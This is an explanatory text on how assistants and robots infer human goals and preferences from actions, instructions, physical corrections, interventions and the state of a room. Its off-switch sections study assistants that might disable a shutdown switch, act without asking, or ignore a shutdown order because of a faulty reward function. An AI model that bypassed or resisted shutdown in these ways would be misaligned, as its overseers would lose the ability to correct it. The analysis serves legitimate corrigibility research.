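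The comparison used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Given the start and end of a trip, each model had to predict the route. The maximum-entropy model's route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model and 72.4% for the fastest route. Most of the improvement over the fastest route therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences, and less came from the choice between the two models.

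The same model can infer where a driver is going before they arrive. If the driver has gone from A to B so far, then

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) × Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination)

where each Z sums exp(θ · f) over all routes between the two points. The fraction is small when the driving so far has brought the driver no closer. In one example, a taxi heading west is unlikely to be going to any of three destinations in the east. The route can't separate the two in the west, so the prior, based on where taxis usually go, decides between them.

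### Inferring a goal during the act

An assistant beside the person must constantly make this kind of inference from unfinished actions, and soon enough to help. The calculation above is fast because the roads and the possible destinations are known. In general, an assistant that uses the Boltzmann formula must first work out the best behaviour for every goal the person might have, which quickly becomes too slow. The formula also describes only mistakes in which the person knows the value of every action but sometimes slips. But people often carry out a bad plan perfectly because they did not think far enough ahead.

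*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) addresses both problems by modelling the person as a planner who searches for a plan, stops after considering a random number of states, follows the partial plan they have found, and searches again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. Using such a model to infer a person's goal from their actions is a form of inverse planning.

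The Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) algorithm starts with a collection of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When the person acts, SIPS extends only the plans that have run out, then reweights each guess by how well it fits what the person did. It can also discard weak guesses and propose new ones. The estimated probability of a goal is the total weight of the guesses that share it. SIPS needs less computation because it models the person as someone who doesn't plan everything in advance.

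One test domain is a maze in which a player wants one of three gems. Locked doors block some paths, and each key opens one door. In one run, the player picks up a key, walks on, and then turns back for a second key that they should have collected earlier. SIPS at first favours the yellow gem, then switches to blue when the player turns back. The Boltzmann model still gives yellow a high probability at that point, because it treats undoing an earlier action as a fairly likely slip. In another run, the player uses their only key on the first door to the blue gem and can no longer reach it. SIPS still infers that the player wanted the blue gem. An assistant needs this ability because people need help most when their plan is failing.

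Eight people also guessed the goals in ten such runs. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann model that had unrealistic advance access to the runs. A Boltzmann model without this access did no better than chance in the maze and took an average of 154 seconds per step, compared with 0.86 for SIPS. But in a taxi problem with only 125 states, where the full calculation is feasible, the Boltzmann model was ahead by the later part of each run, ranking the true goal first 92% of the time, compared with 67% for SIPS. When five people played the maze, SIPS ranked the right gem first 79% of the time after three quarters of the run.

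### Adding an instruction to the actions

People who want help often speak as well as act. Suppose the person in our kitchen reaches for the tea tin and says, "Could you get the pot?" The house has a teapot and a coffee pot, and the person would have used the same words for either, so the request alone leaves the assistant's belief that the person wants tea at 0.5. The reach raises it to 0.881, but the assistant would not have known from the reach alone that the person wanted a pot fetched.

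Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that combines the two kinds of evidence. Its human model is a person who makes a plan for both parties, carries out their own part, and sometimes mentions a few of the important steps. Leaving out the uncertainty about the plan, the belief in a goal g changes as

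b′(g) ∝ b(g) × P(person's action | g) × P(person's words | g)

A planner supplies the first probability. For the second, CLIPS lists steps the person might have wanted to mention, such as "hand over key 1, which is red". A language model then estimates how likely the person would be to use their actual words to express each step.

The formula doesn't treat the assistant's own actions as evidence of the person's plan, even though that plan includes a part for the assistant. The assistant chose its actions itself, so they reveal nothing about the person. If they were counted as evidence, an assistant that had stood still would conclude that the person has a goal for which no help is needed.

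Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in the maze, now with four gems and a second player, and on 25 in a simulated home. In one household problem, a person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer from the plates that it should bring three of each. The researchers also ran CLIPS with only the actions or only the words. For comparison, 100 people judged the maze problems, with 50 ratings for each problem.

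| | CLIPS | Words only | Actions only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the true goal, maze | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Probability given to the true goal, home | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.25 | not tested |
| Correlation with people's goal judgements, maze | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.15 | – |
| Length of the resulting plan relative to CLIPS, maze | 1.00 | 1.26 | 1.68 | – |

When CLIPS had only the person's actions, it did hardly better than chance in the maze, because the person had often done too little to reveal which gem they wanted. With only the words, it couldn't tell which of three red keys the person meant. In the home, the words-only version picked nearly all the right objects but also many wrong ones, as we would expect if it knew to bring forks but not how many. When the person asked for one red key but needed two to reach the gem, CLIPS fetched both, while a program that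 took the instruction literally did not.

We can't infer from these figures how much actions would add in an ordinary kitchen, because the researchers wrote the problems to vary how much the words and the actions revealed. They also allowed only one instruction in the maze, since more would have made the goal obvious. This suggests that someone willing to keep talking can often make up for what the assistant fails to see. The person the assistant then helped was also simulated, and followed much the same kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes.

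### When nobody has listed the goals

SIPS and CLIPS both choose from a list of goals that a developer wrote in advance. Writing that list is manageable when the only possible goals are four gems, but people in a real kitchen might be making anything. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose the goals.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to propose 20 hypotheses about what a person likes and to estimate how likely each possible action would be under each one. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule. In the main test, somebody walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, finds it closed, and goes back to the Chinese one. This suggests that they like Japanese food best. With GPT-4o, the method gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4%,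 compared with 1.2% when GPT-4o answered directly and 11.9% when it reasoned step by step. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still turned back, the method's probability for the hypothesis fell to 0.3%.

Having ordinary code do the final calculation helped weaker models most. With code, answers tracked the exact Bayesian ones for all seven models tested, compared with only three when the language model also did that calculation. Another test concerns the earlier problem of choices people make because they have few options. A fictional colleague, Alice, eats what she likes at only one of four meals, because of illness or what is available at the other three. The method gave her true tastes a probability of 0.371. When the model answered directly, it gave them 0.047 and mostly concluded that she likes plain food.

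A language model can also write the description of the task. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to turn written rules and pictures into a formal planning problem. An inverse planner then infers the person's goals from their actions. The same action can therefore suggest different goals under different rules. In one maze, a player passes some nearby keys and heads for one further away, which suggests that they want gem B. If the rules say that keys can be reused, the distant key also opens the way to gem A, and both people and the system then rate the two gems as about equally likely goals.

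On a task about choosing between food trucks, the system's estimates of what the person wanted had a correlation of 0.75 with human judgements. Without the planner, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 0.45 and GPT-4o reached 0.15. But on four of the five maze variants, o3 did about as well as the full system. o3 also did far better than GPT-4o almost everywhere, so newer models have probably come even closer to the full system. The scores measure agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about what somebody wants. *AutoToM* (2025) relies even more on the language model, using it to propose the hypotheses and estimate every probability, including those for what the person believes and can see.

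Models that do all the reasoning themselves don't always make good use of an action. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model inferring a person's goal as they stack lettered blocks. In one case, it uses a single move to cut 21 possible goals to 8. In another, it reasons about how to narrow the list but still gives every goal the same likelihood.

Evidence from everyday life is much messier than evidence from mazes and blocks. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) tests whether a model in smart glasses can infer what the wearer wants before they ask. It uses 3,477 recordings from 348 people, with video, sound, digital context and information about the wearer's past. Larger models did clearly better, but the models still produced relevant goals only 55% of the time.

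Some recent systems narrow the problem by choosing when to infer the person's goal. The robot in *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning* (2026) waits until the person has finished moving an object, then uses the result to infer the next sub-goal and decide whether to help. BALI, the system in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), can also ask a question. In its cooking example, the robot fetches pasta after the person asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils water. The person's actions don't reveal which sauce they want, so the robot asks, "Do you want red or white sauce?"

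Another way to avoid listing goals is to predict the person's next action from their past routine and have the robot do it for them. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) argues that this ignores the purpose behind the actions. A robot that works this way also treats every action as equally worth taking over, though the person might be glad to have it lay the table but annoyed if it poured their tea. The paper also criticises goal inference, because existing methods need someone to supply a complete list of goals and a record of which goal lay behind each past action.

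Past behaviour can still give an assistant that infers goals a better prior. In *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026), the robot remembers how each user has acted and been helped over several days, because the same cue can call for different help depending on the person. Filling the kettle gave our assistant no evidence about whether the person wanted tea or coffee. But if this person has made tea on nine mornings out of ten, the assistant can start with a belief of 0.9 that they want tea. Setting out the teapot then has an expected reward of 0.7, and the assistant can do it before the person has reached for either tin.

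## Reading corrections, interventions and shut-offs

Suppose the assistant in our kitchen is a robot arm carrying a full mug to the table, and the person takes hold of the arm and pushes it lower. Until now the assistant has learned from people doing their own part of a task. A correction like this changes the assistant's part, so the assistant can compare what it had planned with what the person seems to want instead.

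### Why a push is evidence

Robots most commonly respond to a push with impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring tied it to its planned path. The arm gives way when somebody pushes, which keeps the person safe, and returns when they let go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) object in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that this treats the push as a disturbance, like a gust of wind. People usually push a robot because they think it is doing something wrong. The robot chose the path that was best under its estimate of the reward function, so if the path is wrong, the estimate probably is too.

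They describe the situation as a POMDP in which the robot can see its own position and speed, x, but not the person's reward parameters θ. The robot applies a force u_R, the person applies a force u_H, and the reward at each step is

r = θ · φ(x, u_R, u_H) − λ‖u_H‖²

Here φ lists features such as the mug's height above the table, and θ holds their weights. The second term is the cost of the person's effort. The robot's observations are the person's pushes, which follow the Boltzmann formula:

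P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ))

The two forces are added because both move the arm. If the robot assumed that every push was equally likely whatever the person wanted, it would learn nothing about θ from a push. A robot that ignores pushes therefore also relies on a human model, in which people push at random.

The robot has to respond within milliseconds or seconds, and nobody can solve this POMDP that fast for an arm with seven joints. Losey and colleagues make three approximations. The robot plans as if it will learn θ at the next step, so it never acts just to find out more. It also keeps a single best estimate of θ instead of a full belief, and it reasons about whole trajectories instead of single forces.

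To get from a force to a trajectory, the robot bends its planned path ξ_R in the direction of the push:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H

U_H contains the person's force at the current moment and zeros at all other times, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A links each point on the path to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly and its two ends stay fixed. The robot treats ξ_H as the path the person intended and assumes that this path earns more reward than ξ_R.

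Let f(ξ) be the total of each feature along a path. After one more approximation, which avoids summing over every other path the person might have wanted, the robot looks for the θ that maximises

θ · (f(ξ_H) − f(ξ_R)) − ‖θ − θ̂‖² / 2α

The first term is the amount by which the person's path beats the robot's. The second keeps the answer close to the robot's current estimate θ̂. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update:

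new θ̂ = θ̂ + α(f(ξ_H) − f(ξ_R))

If a feature has a higher total on the person's path than on the robot's, its weight goes up. The learning rate α comes from the variance of the robot's prior, so a robot that starts out less sure learns more from each push.

Suppose the two features are how close the mug stays to the table and how upright it is. The person pushes the arm down, which raises the first total by 0.4 but also tips the mug slightly, lowering the second by 0.1. With α at 0.5, the weights change by +0.2 and −0.05. The robot plans a new path with these weights and carries the mug lower for the rest of the trip. If it later passes a second table, it will stay low there too. But it will also put slightly less weight on keeping the mug upright, and so on not spilling the tea.

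Losey and colleagues therefore tried a second rule, which assumes that people mean to change only one feature at a time. It updates only the feature that changed most, so the −0.05 disappears. But if the push had tipped the mug more than it lowered the arm, this rule would have updated on the accidental tilt and ignored the lowering the person wanted.

### What happened when people pushed the arm

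The first user study compared a robot that learned from pushes with one that used only impedance control. Ten people worked with a seven-joint arm that carried a cup. The arm started each task with the wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or moved it over a laptop. The researchers chose the right objective, showed participants the path they should aim for, and asked them to correct the robot with as little interaction as possible.

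People used significantly less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned, and the robot's path was closer to the right one. They also rated it much higher on most of a questionnaire:

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 (higher is better) | Robot that learned | Impedance control only |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 5.10 | 1.70 |
| Needed little correction | 5.10 | 1.25 |
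| Worked with the person | 4.80 | 1.80 |

However, participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". This is a problem because a person who can't tell what the robot has learned doesn't know whether to push again.

In the second study, 12 people used both versions of the learning rule. When the robot had the wrong weights for both table height and cup angle, updating one feature at a time gave a final estimate closer to the true weights. When only the table weight was wrong, the one-at-a-time version kept the already correct cup weight more accurate but ended up with a worse table weight. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people said they had less to undo. The two versions did not differ significantly in how much force people used or how long they spent pushing.

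These studies show that people can convey an objective by pushing the robot, at least when someone has told them what the objective is. The robot also started with the two or three relevant features, and nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds. If somebody pushes the arm because its motor is too loud, a robot with no feature for noise will change the weight of another feature. A later section covers how a robot can detect corrections that don't fit its model.

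The update also treats each push as separate evidence. Suppose the person pulls the arm away from a laptop but lifts the arm too high, then presses it back down. The two pushes make sense together as a single sideways move. Li, Canberk and colleagues extended the method to such connected sequences in 2021. In 2022 Mehta and Losey combined demonstrations, corrections and preferences in one method that needs no list of features. It trains a group of neural networks to score what the person did higher than similar alternatives.

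### What the timing adds

The person in our kitchen also chose when to push. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık (2025) criticises earlier methods for often treating every intervention as the same penalty, which loses information about what the person was trying to achieve.

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models a person's decision to step in. If a robot were moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, you would probably grab its arm because you'd expect it to knock the jar off. If the jar were plastic, you might let the robot carry on. You have to decide before the robot hits the jar, so your decision depends on what you expect the robot to do and how much harm it would cause.

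If the person would choose action a when in control, the model gives the probability that they step in as

P(step in | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

E averages over the actions a′ that the person expects from the robot, and c reflects the effort of stepping in. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The model also averages over the person's own choice of a, which it assumes is Boltzmann-rational.

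The formula also shows what the robot can learn when nobody steps in. Suppose the robot thinks it is equally likely to be doing the right thing or the wrong thing, and the person knows which. Stepping in would gain 2 if the robot is wrong and nothing if it is right. With c at 1, the person steps in with probability 0.841 if the robot is wrong and 0.159 if it is right. If they do nothing, the robot's belief that it is right rises from 0.5 to 0.841. If stepping in is harder, with c at 3, those probabilities fall to 0.159 and 0.001, and the belief rises only to 0.543. A robot with a stiff arm or a hidden stop button should therefore treat the lack of intervention as only weak evidence that it is right.

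It should also be careful about adding up silences, because they may all have the same cause, such as the person answering the door. If it treated ten silent moments as ten separate pieces of evidence, its belief would rise to 0.85 even with c at 3.

Even when an attentive person doesn't step in, that shows only that the robot's action was good enough to leave alone. Some earlier methods trained the robot to copy its own actions whenever nobody stepped in, as if the person had demonstrated them. In MILE, the lack of intervention only makes it less likely that the person knew of a much better action.

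MILE trains the robot's policy together with a second neural network that represents what the person expects the robot to do. It needs no reward function because, as we saw earlier, a Boltzmann-rational person's action probabilities give the differences in value between actions. In one test, a real robot arm had to fit an octagonal block through a hole barely larger than the block, which its initial policy could not do. In each round of training, a person watched three attempts and took over with a game controller when they wanted. After four rounds the robot succeeded 80% of the time, while the methods MILE was compared with hardly improved.

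MILE also did best or tied for best on four simulated tasks, but the simulated people in those tasks stepped in according to MILE's own formula. A study in which ten people supervised the real arm is better evidence for the formula. MILE predicted their interventions more accurately than either a neural network trained on the earlier rounds or always predicting that nobody would step in. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model uses only the current state and assumes that people know what the robot is about to do. Real people may wait to take over until the robot makes a mistake they can still fix.

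### Looking forward and back from an intervention

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) show the person a forecast of what the robot will do, which avoids having to guess what the person expects it to do. In a driving simulator, a line of dots marks where the car will go over the next second if it keeps doing the same thing. The person takes over if the dots lead to a crash.

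People usually take over before the car reaches a dangerous state, so it gets few demonstrations of what to do there. Cai and colleagues address this by also applying each intervention to the future states in the forecast. If the person steers left where the car would have gone straight, the method records a preference for left over straight in the present state and in each of the next L predicted states. The policy then learns to make the preferred action more likely than the other.

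If L is too small, the car learns nothing about the dangerous states further ahead. If L is too large, some of the recorded preferences will be wrong, because steering left may be correct at one moment but put the car in a ditch a second later. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the person's, with one term for each of these problems and one for imperfect training. In the driving task, an L of four steps worked best.

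With a real person supervising, the car completed 76% of its test drives after 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of which the person controlled. The best competing method reached 46% and needed the person to control 4,900 steps. When Cai and colleagues used a neural network as the supervisor, removing the preferences over future states lowered the success rate from 81% to 42%. All the driving and robot-arm tasks were simulated, and the method assumes that the person always knows the right correction. A real kitchen would be harder to forecast, especially with a person moving around in it.

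*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) also considers what the robot did before the person stepped in. It uses 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a seven-joint arm as it picked up and moved objects. Each correction splits the robot's planned path into the part it carried out and the part it never reached, and adds the path the person supplied instead.

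Each correction yields two sets of preference pairs. The post-intervention pairs rank the person's path above the part of the robot's path that it never reached. One version compares the two paths as wholes, and another compares them at 30 matching points. The pre-intervention pairs rank the moments before the person stepped in. In one version, each moment is worse than the one before it, on the theory that people watch a robot's behaviour get worse until they will no longer tolerate it. In another, the value of the moments rises to a peak and then falls. A small neural network then learns a value function that agrees with the pairs.

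Nobody can observe the person's true values, so Wang and Fitzgerald test the learned values in two indirect ways. In goal inference, the method has to work out where the person wanted the object to go. The error measures the mismatch between its probabilities and a target centred on the true goal, with 0 for a perfect match. In correction forecasting, it has to predict how many seconds remain before the person steps in. In the runs used to choose between designs, the average errors were:

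| Preference pairs | Goal inference error | Forecasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Post-intervention, whole paths | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| Post-intervention, matching points | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Pre-intervention, steady fall | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Pre-intervention, peak then fall | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

The post-intervention pairs at matching points were best for finding the goal, and the steady fall was best for predicting the intervention. Wang and Fitzgerald combined the two, and the combination did well on both tests and beat a version of MILE that they had adapted to learn values. They conclude that how and when people correct a robot provide complementary information. But in the final comparison, the combination was not significantly better than the steady fall alone on either test, so the moments before an intervention were surprisingly informative on their own, even about the goal.

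The results held up for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Shuffling the order of the values made the forecasts worse for most versions, which suggests that they depend on how the values change over time. However, every path in the data includes a correction, so the method predicts when a person will step in, assuming they will, and can't yet predict whether they will step in at all. Wang and Fitzgerald also haven't used the learned values to control a robot.

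If people do watch a robot get worse before they act, their inaction doesn't always mean approval. A robot that treated every uncorrected moment as approved would learn to repeat what it did in the seconds just before the push, when the person was probably already unhappy.

### The off switch

The assistant learns less from a shut-off than from a push, because a shut-off doesn't show what the person wants instead. It shows only that the person would rather the assistant do nothing than what it was doing or about to do. A shut-off is therefore the limiting case of a correction, and it is simple enough to work out exactly when an assistant should allow it.

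In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the assistant has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the person, for example by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, telling the person what it plans to do and waiting while they decide whether to switch it off. The planned action is worth U to the person, and being off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the assistant has only a belief about it.

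If the person is perfectly rational, they let the assistant continue when U is positive and switch it off when U is negative. The three choices then have these expected values:

- Act: E[U]
- Switch off: 0
- Defer: E[max(U, 0)]

Deferring is never worse than the others, because it keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. Its advantage over the better of the other two is

Δ = min(E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)])

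The advantage of deferring is greater than zero whenever the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative. With the teapot's values of 1 and −2 and a belief of 0.881 in tea, acting at once has an expected value of 0.643 and deferring has one of 0.881, so the advantage is 0.238. An assistant that was certain about the tea would gain nothing by deferring.

Real people make mistakes. If the person is Boltzmann-rational, they let the assistant continue with probability

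π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

With β at 1, a tea drinker accepts the teapot with probability 0.731 and a coffee drinker with probability 0.119. Deferring is now worth 0.881 × 0.731 − 0.119 × 2 × 0.119 = 0.616, less than the 0.643 from acting. The person would prevent some mistakes but more often stop the assistant from doing something useful.

The same result follows from what the assistant would believe after the person pressed the switch. A tea drinker presses it by mistake with probability 0.269, and a coffee drinker presses it with probability 0.881. The press lowers the belief in tea from 0.881 to 0.693, but the teapot still has an expected value of about 0.08, so the assistant would believe that the person had probably made a mistake. In general, deferring beats acting exactly when a press would leave the planned action with a negative expected value, so this assistant leaves its switch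 alone only if a press would change its decision.

With β at 1, that holds while the belief in tea is below about 0.87. With a more careful person, at β = 3, it holds up to about 0.98. For a belief about U that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the advantage of deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(override)

Here π′ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to U, and an override is any decision that differs from the assistant's best guess. The assistant has more reason to defer when it is unsure and the person is a good judge, and less when it is confident and the person often gets things wrong. In their example of the second case, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis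 to any belief and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that whether the assistant should defer depends on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an assistant becomes less useful if its designer tries to make it safer by making it less certain than its evidence justifies. The assistant can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

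They also point out that the switch is the only source of information about U in their game. An assistant in a kitchen has many others. It might disable the switch, watch the person, and then decide for itself whether the teapot was a good idea. The game gives it no reason to keep the switch working while it learns in other ways.

### If the assistant has the wrong reward function

The argument for deferring assumes that the assistant's belief is sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers what happens if a programmer has made a mistake. In the example, an assistant can do a safe job worth 1 or a risky job worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky job is therefore worth either 2 or −50. But in one case in ten, a sign error in the software makes the assistant use 2 + 52θ instead.

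An assistant with the error thinks the risky job is worth at least 2 whatever θ is. If the person orders it to shut down, it updates its belief about θ, finds the risky job still looks better than 0, and carries on. This leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. The most anyone can gain is 2, so the person would be better off without the assistant, whatever orders they give.

An assistant with a hard-coded shutdown does better. The person always orders the safe job and presses the button if the assistant starts the risky one. This strategy earns 0.9 on average. It still fails if the assistant can reach the risky job by a route where the button doesn't work, because a faulty assistant has a reason to take that route. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, since a working assistant would then shut down too.

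A natural reply is that the assistant should have been uncertain about its reward formula as well as θ. Suppose it had assigned a 10% probability to the formula with the correct sign, and thought that people order a shutdown by mistake only 1% of the time. After a shutdown order, its expected reward for carrying on would be about −38, so it would stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn more generally that an overconfident assistant will be hard to correct.

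But this repair works only because we knew which error to allow for. Carey argues that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause similar problems, and that no assistant can reason about every possible error. A shutdown button is there for the errors nobody predicted, so Carey prefers a shutdown that relies on one small, verified module to one that relies on the whole reward function and prior being right. I think this is the stronger position for a real system because the two approaches can be used together. Uncertainty gives a working assistant a reason to accept correction, and the separate module still works in some cases where the assistant is uncertain about the wrong things.

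### If the assistant knows things the person doesn't

Even with a correct belief and a perfectly rational person, deferring can be the wrong choice. In the original game the person knows everything the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code that will delete files for a person. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

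| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks for permission, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. Someone with version 1.0 should refuse, since the average value for them is −1, and someone with version 2.0 should agree, since the average for them is 2. This is worth 1 overall. The best plan, worth 7/4, is to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. Someone with version 1.0 then gets the benefit of legacy code that they would have refused out of caution.

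The assistant bypasses the person here for the person's own good, and both of them would choose this plan in advance. But this looks the same to an observer as an assistant avoiding control for worse reasons.

One reply is that the assistant should tell the person what it knows before it asks. If it says which type of code it has, the person can approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, which is worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that always deferring is among the best plans if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. The same is true if the person already knows everything the assistant does.

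Partial fixes are less reliable. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which the assistant should defer less often once the person has more information, or once the assistant can send one more message. In a variant of the file example, if the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should ask about both types of code. If the person can see the full number, the assistant should ask about only one type. The extra information makes a better combination of outcomes possible, but only if the assistant sometimes acts without asking.

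All of this assumes that asking has no downside and that the game lasts one step. If each question takes some of the person's attention, the case for deferring gets weaker. In the teapot example, deferring loses its advantage of 0.238 once the harm from an interruption exceeds that amount. An assistant that knows much more than the person also can't list everything it has observed, so it has to choose what to mention, and that choice limits how good the person's decision can be.

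## Reading the state a person leaves behind

In every case so far, the assistant was there when the person acted. But a household robot usually arrives in a home where people have been acting for years. Suppose it finds an intact vase in the middle of a floor that people cross every day. The robot has never seen anybody walk past the vase, and nobody has mentioned it. Still, people who didn't care about the vase would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot has a reason to go around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) showed how a robot can use the state it starts in as evidence of what people want.

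The state a person leaves behind is useful evidence because it covers things people forget to say. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes an imagined robot waiter that earns a reward for each dish it serves. The robot might knock over the wine bottles in its hurry, because nobody thought to include them in the reward function. People rarely list what should stay the same, since there is so much of it and they are used to having it.

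### Adding up the possible histories

The assistant sees the present state s₀ but not the actions that led to it. It therefore considers every history of T steps that could have ended in s₀, and adds up their probabilities for each possible θ:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(s₋T) Π π(a | s, θ) p(s′ | s, a)

The sum runs over the histories and the product over the steps in each one. P(s₋T) is the probability of the starting state, π is the person's Boltzmann-rational policy, and p gives the transition probabilities. As before, Bayes' rule makes b′(θ) proportional to P(s₀ | θ) b(θ).

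Suppose the person has crossed the room once, starting with the vase intact. They could have walked straight through it or gone round it on the left or the right. Going round costs them 1 in time and effort. If they care about the vase, breaking it costs them 3, and otherwise it costs nothing. With β at 1, the probabilities are:

| | Straight through | Round the left | Round the right | Vase intact |
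|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the vase | 0.063 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.937 |
| Doesn't care | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.424 |

Two histories end with an intact vase. The assistant never finds out which way the person went, but it can still update its belief by adding the two probabilities. If it began with a belief of 0.5 that the person cares, its new belief is 0.937 / (0.937 + 0.424) = 0.688.

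If the vase has survived ten crossings, the belief rises to 0.9996. But there are then 1,024 histories to add up, and a real home would have far more. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), avoids listing them by working forward one step at a time and merging histories that reach the same state. It searches for the single most probable θ. Shah and colleagues also tried sampling the whole belief, much as Ramachandran and Amir did, but found this slower and noisier.

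The formula also explains why some features of a room are poor evidence of what a person wants. Dust settles on its own, so a dusty vase is compatible with most reward functions. But an assistant can only work this out if it has an accurate model of how dust behaves. If its model had dust appearing only where people put it, the assistant would infer that somebody wanted a dusty vase. RLSP avoids this mistake because its designers give it the exact transition probabilities and a list of the relevant features.

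### Tests in small rooms

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in grid worlds where a simulated person, Alice, acts first and a robot then takes over. The robot receives a specified reward, which usually leaves out something Alice cares about. It multiplies this reward by a weight λ, which the researchers tuned, and adds it to the reward it has inferred from the room. They compared this robot with one that used only the specified reward and with two that also had a penalty for side effects. One penalty applied to any change in the room's features. The other, called relative reachability, applied when the robot made other states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

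| Did the robot do what Alice wanted? | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to a door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to pick | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward includes this | Yes | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, and the reward omits this | No | No | No | Yes |
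| Vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the second room, the robot that was penalized for every change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in the same place. RLSP put no weight on the train's location, since the train would have moved regardless of what Alice wanted.

The apple and battery rooms show that a robot can also learn things to do from a state. The apple-picking robot had no instructions. It saw two apples in a basket that had started out empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples there, and picked more. Shah and colleagues aren't sure this is desirable, because a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one it was given. In the battery rooms, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. RLSP correctly inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked having batteries around, because the state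 fits both explanations almost equally well.

RLSP failed in the last room because the vase stood on the robot's route but nowhere near Alice's. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned almost nothing about her preferences from the vase and walked over it. As with actions, a state is evidence of preferences only when people with different preferences would have left different states. When nobody had a reason to touch an object, it is safer to penalize the robot for changing it.

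### Where the history starts and how long it lasts

The robot in that room had been given Alice's starting position. When Shah and colleagues specified only that she could have started anywhere, it avoided the vase. Some of the possible histories now had her walking from the other side of the room, where the shortest path led through the vase, so the intact vase became evidence that she wanted it unbroken. In the first room, leaving the start unknown weakened the evidence about the vase, because many of the added histories never went near it. RLSP still avoided the vase. It also stopped treating carpets as desirable, a mistake it had made because most routes from the known start crossed one.

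The assumed time span T matters more. If it is too short, almost any goal could explain the few actions Alice had time for. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to leave alone, since a vase that has lasted longer is stronger evidence that Alice avoids breaking it, but the robot gets worse at inferring tasks. If it assumes Alice had 100 steps and sees that she picked two apples, it infers that she hardly wanted apples, when she may have had only a few steps. In these tests, a robot with the wrong T did at worst about as well as one that used only the specified reward. Shah and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside grid worlds.

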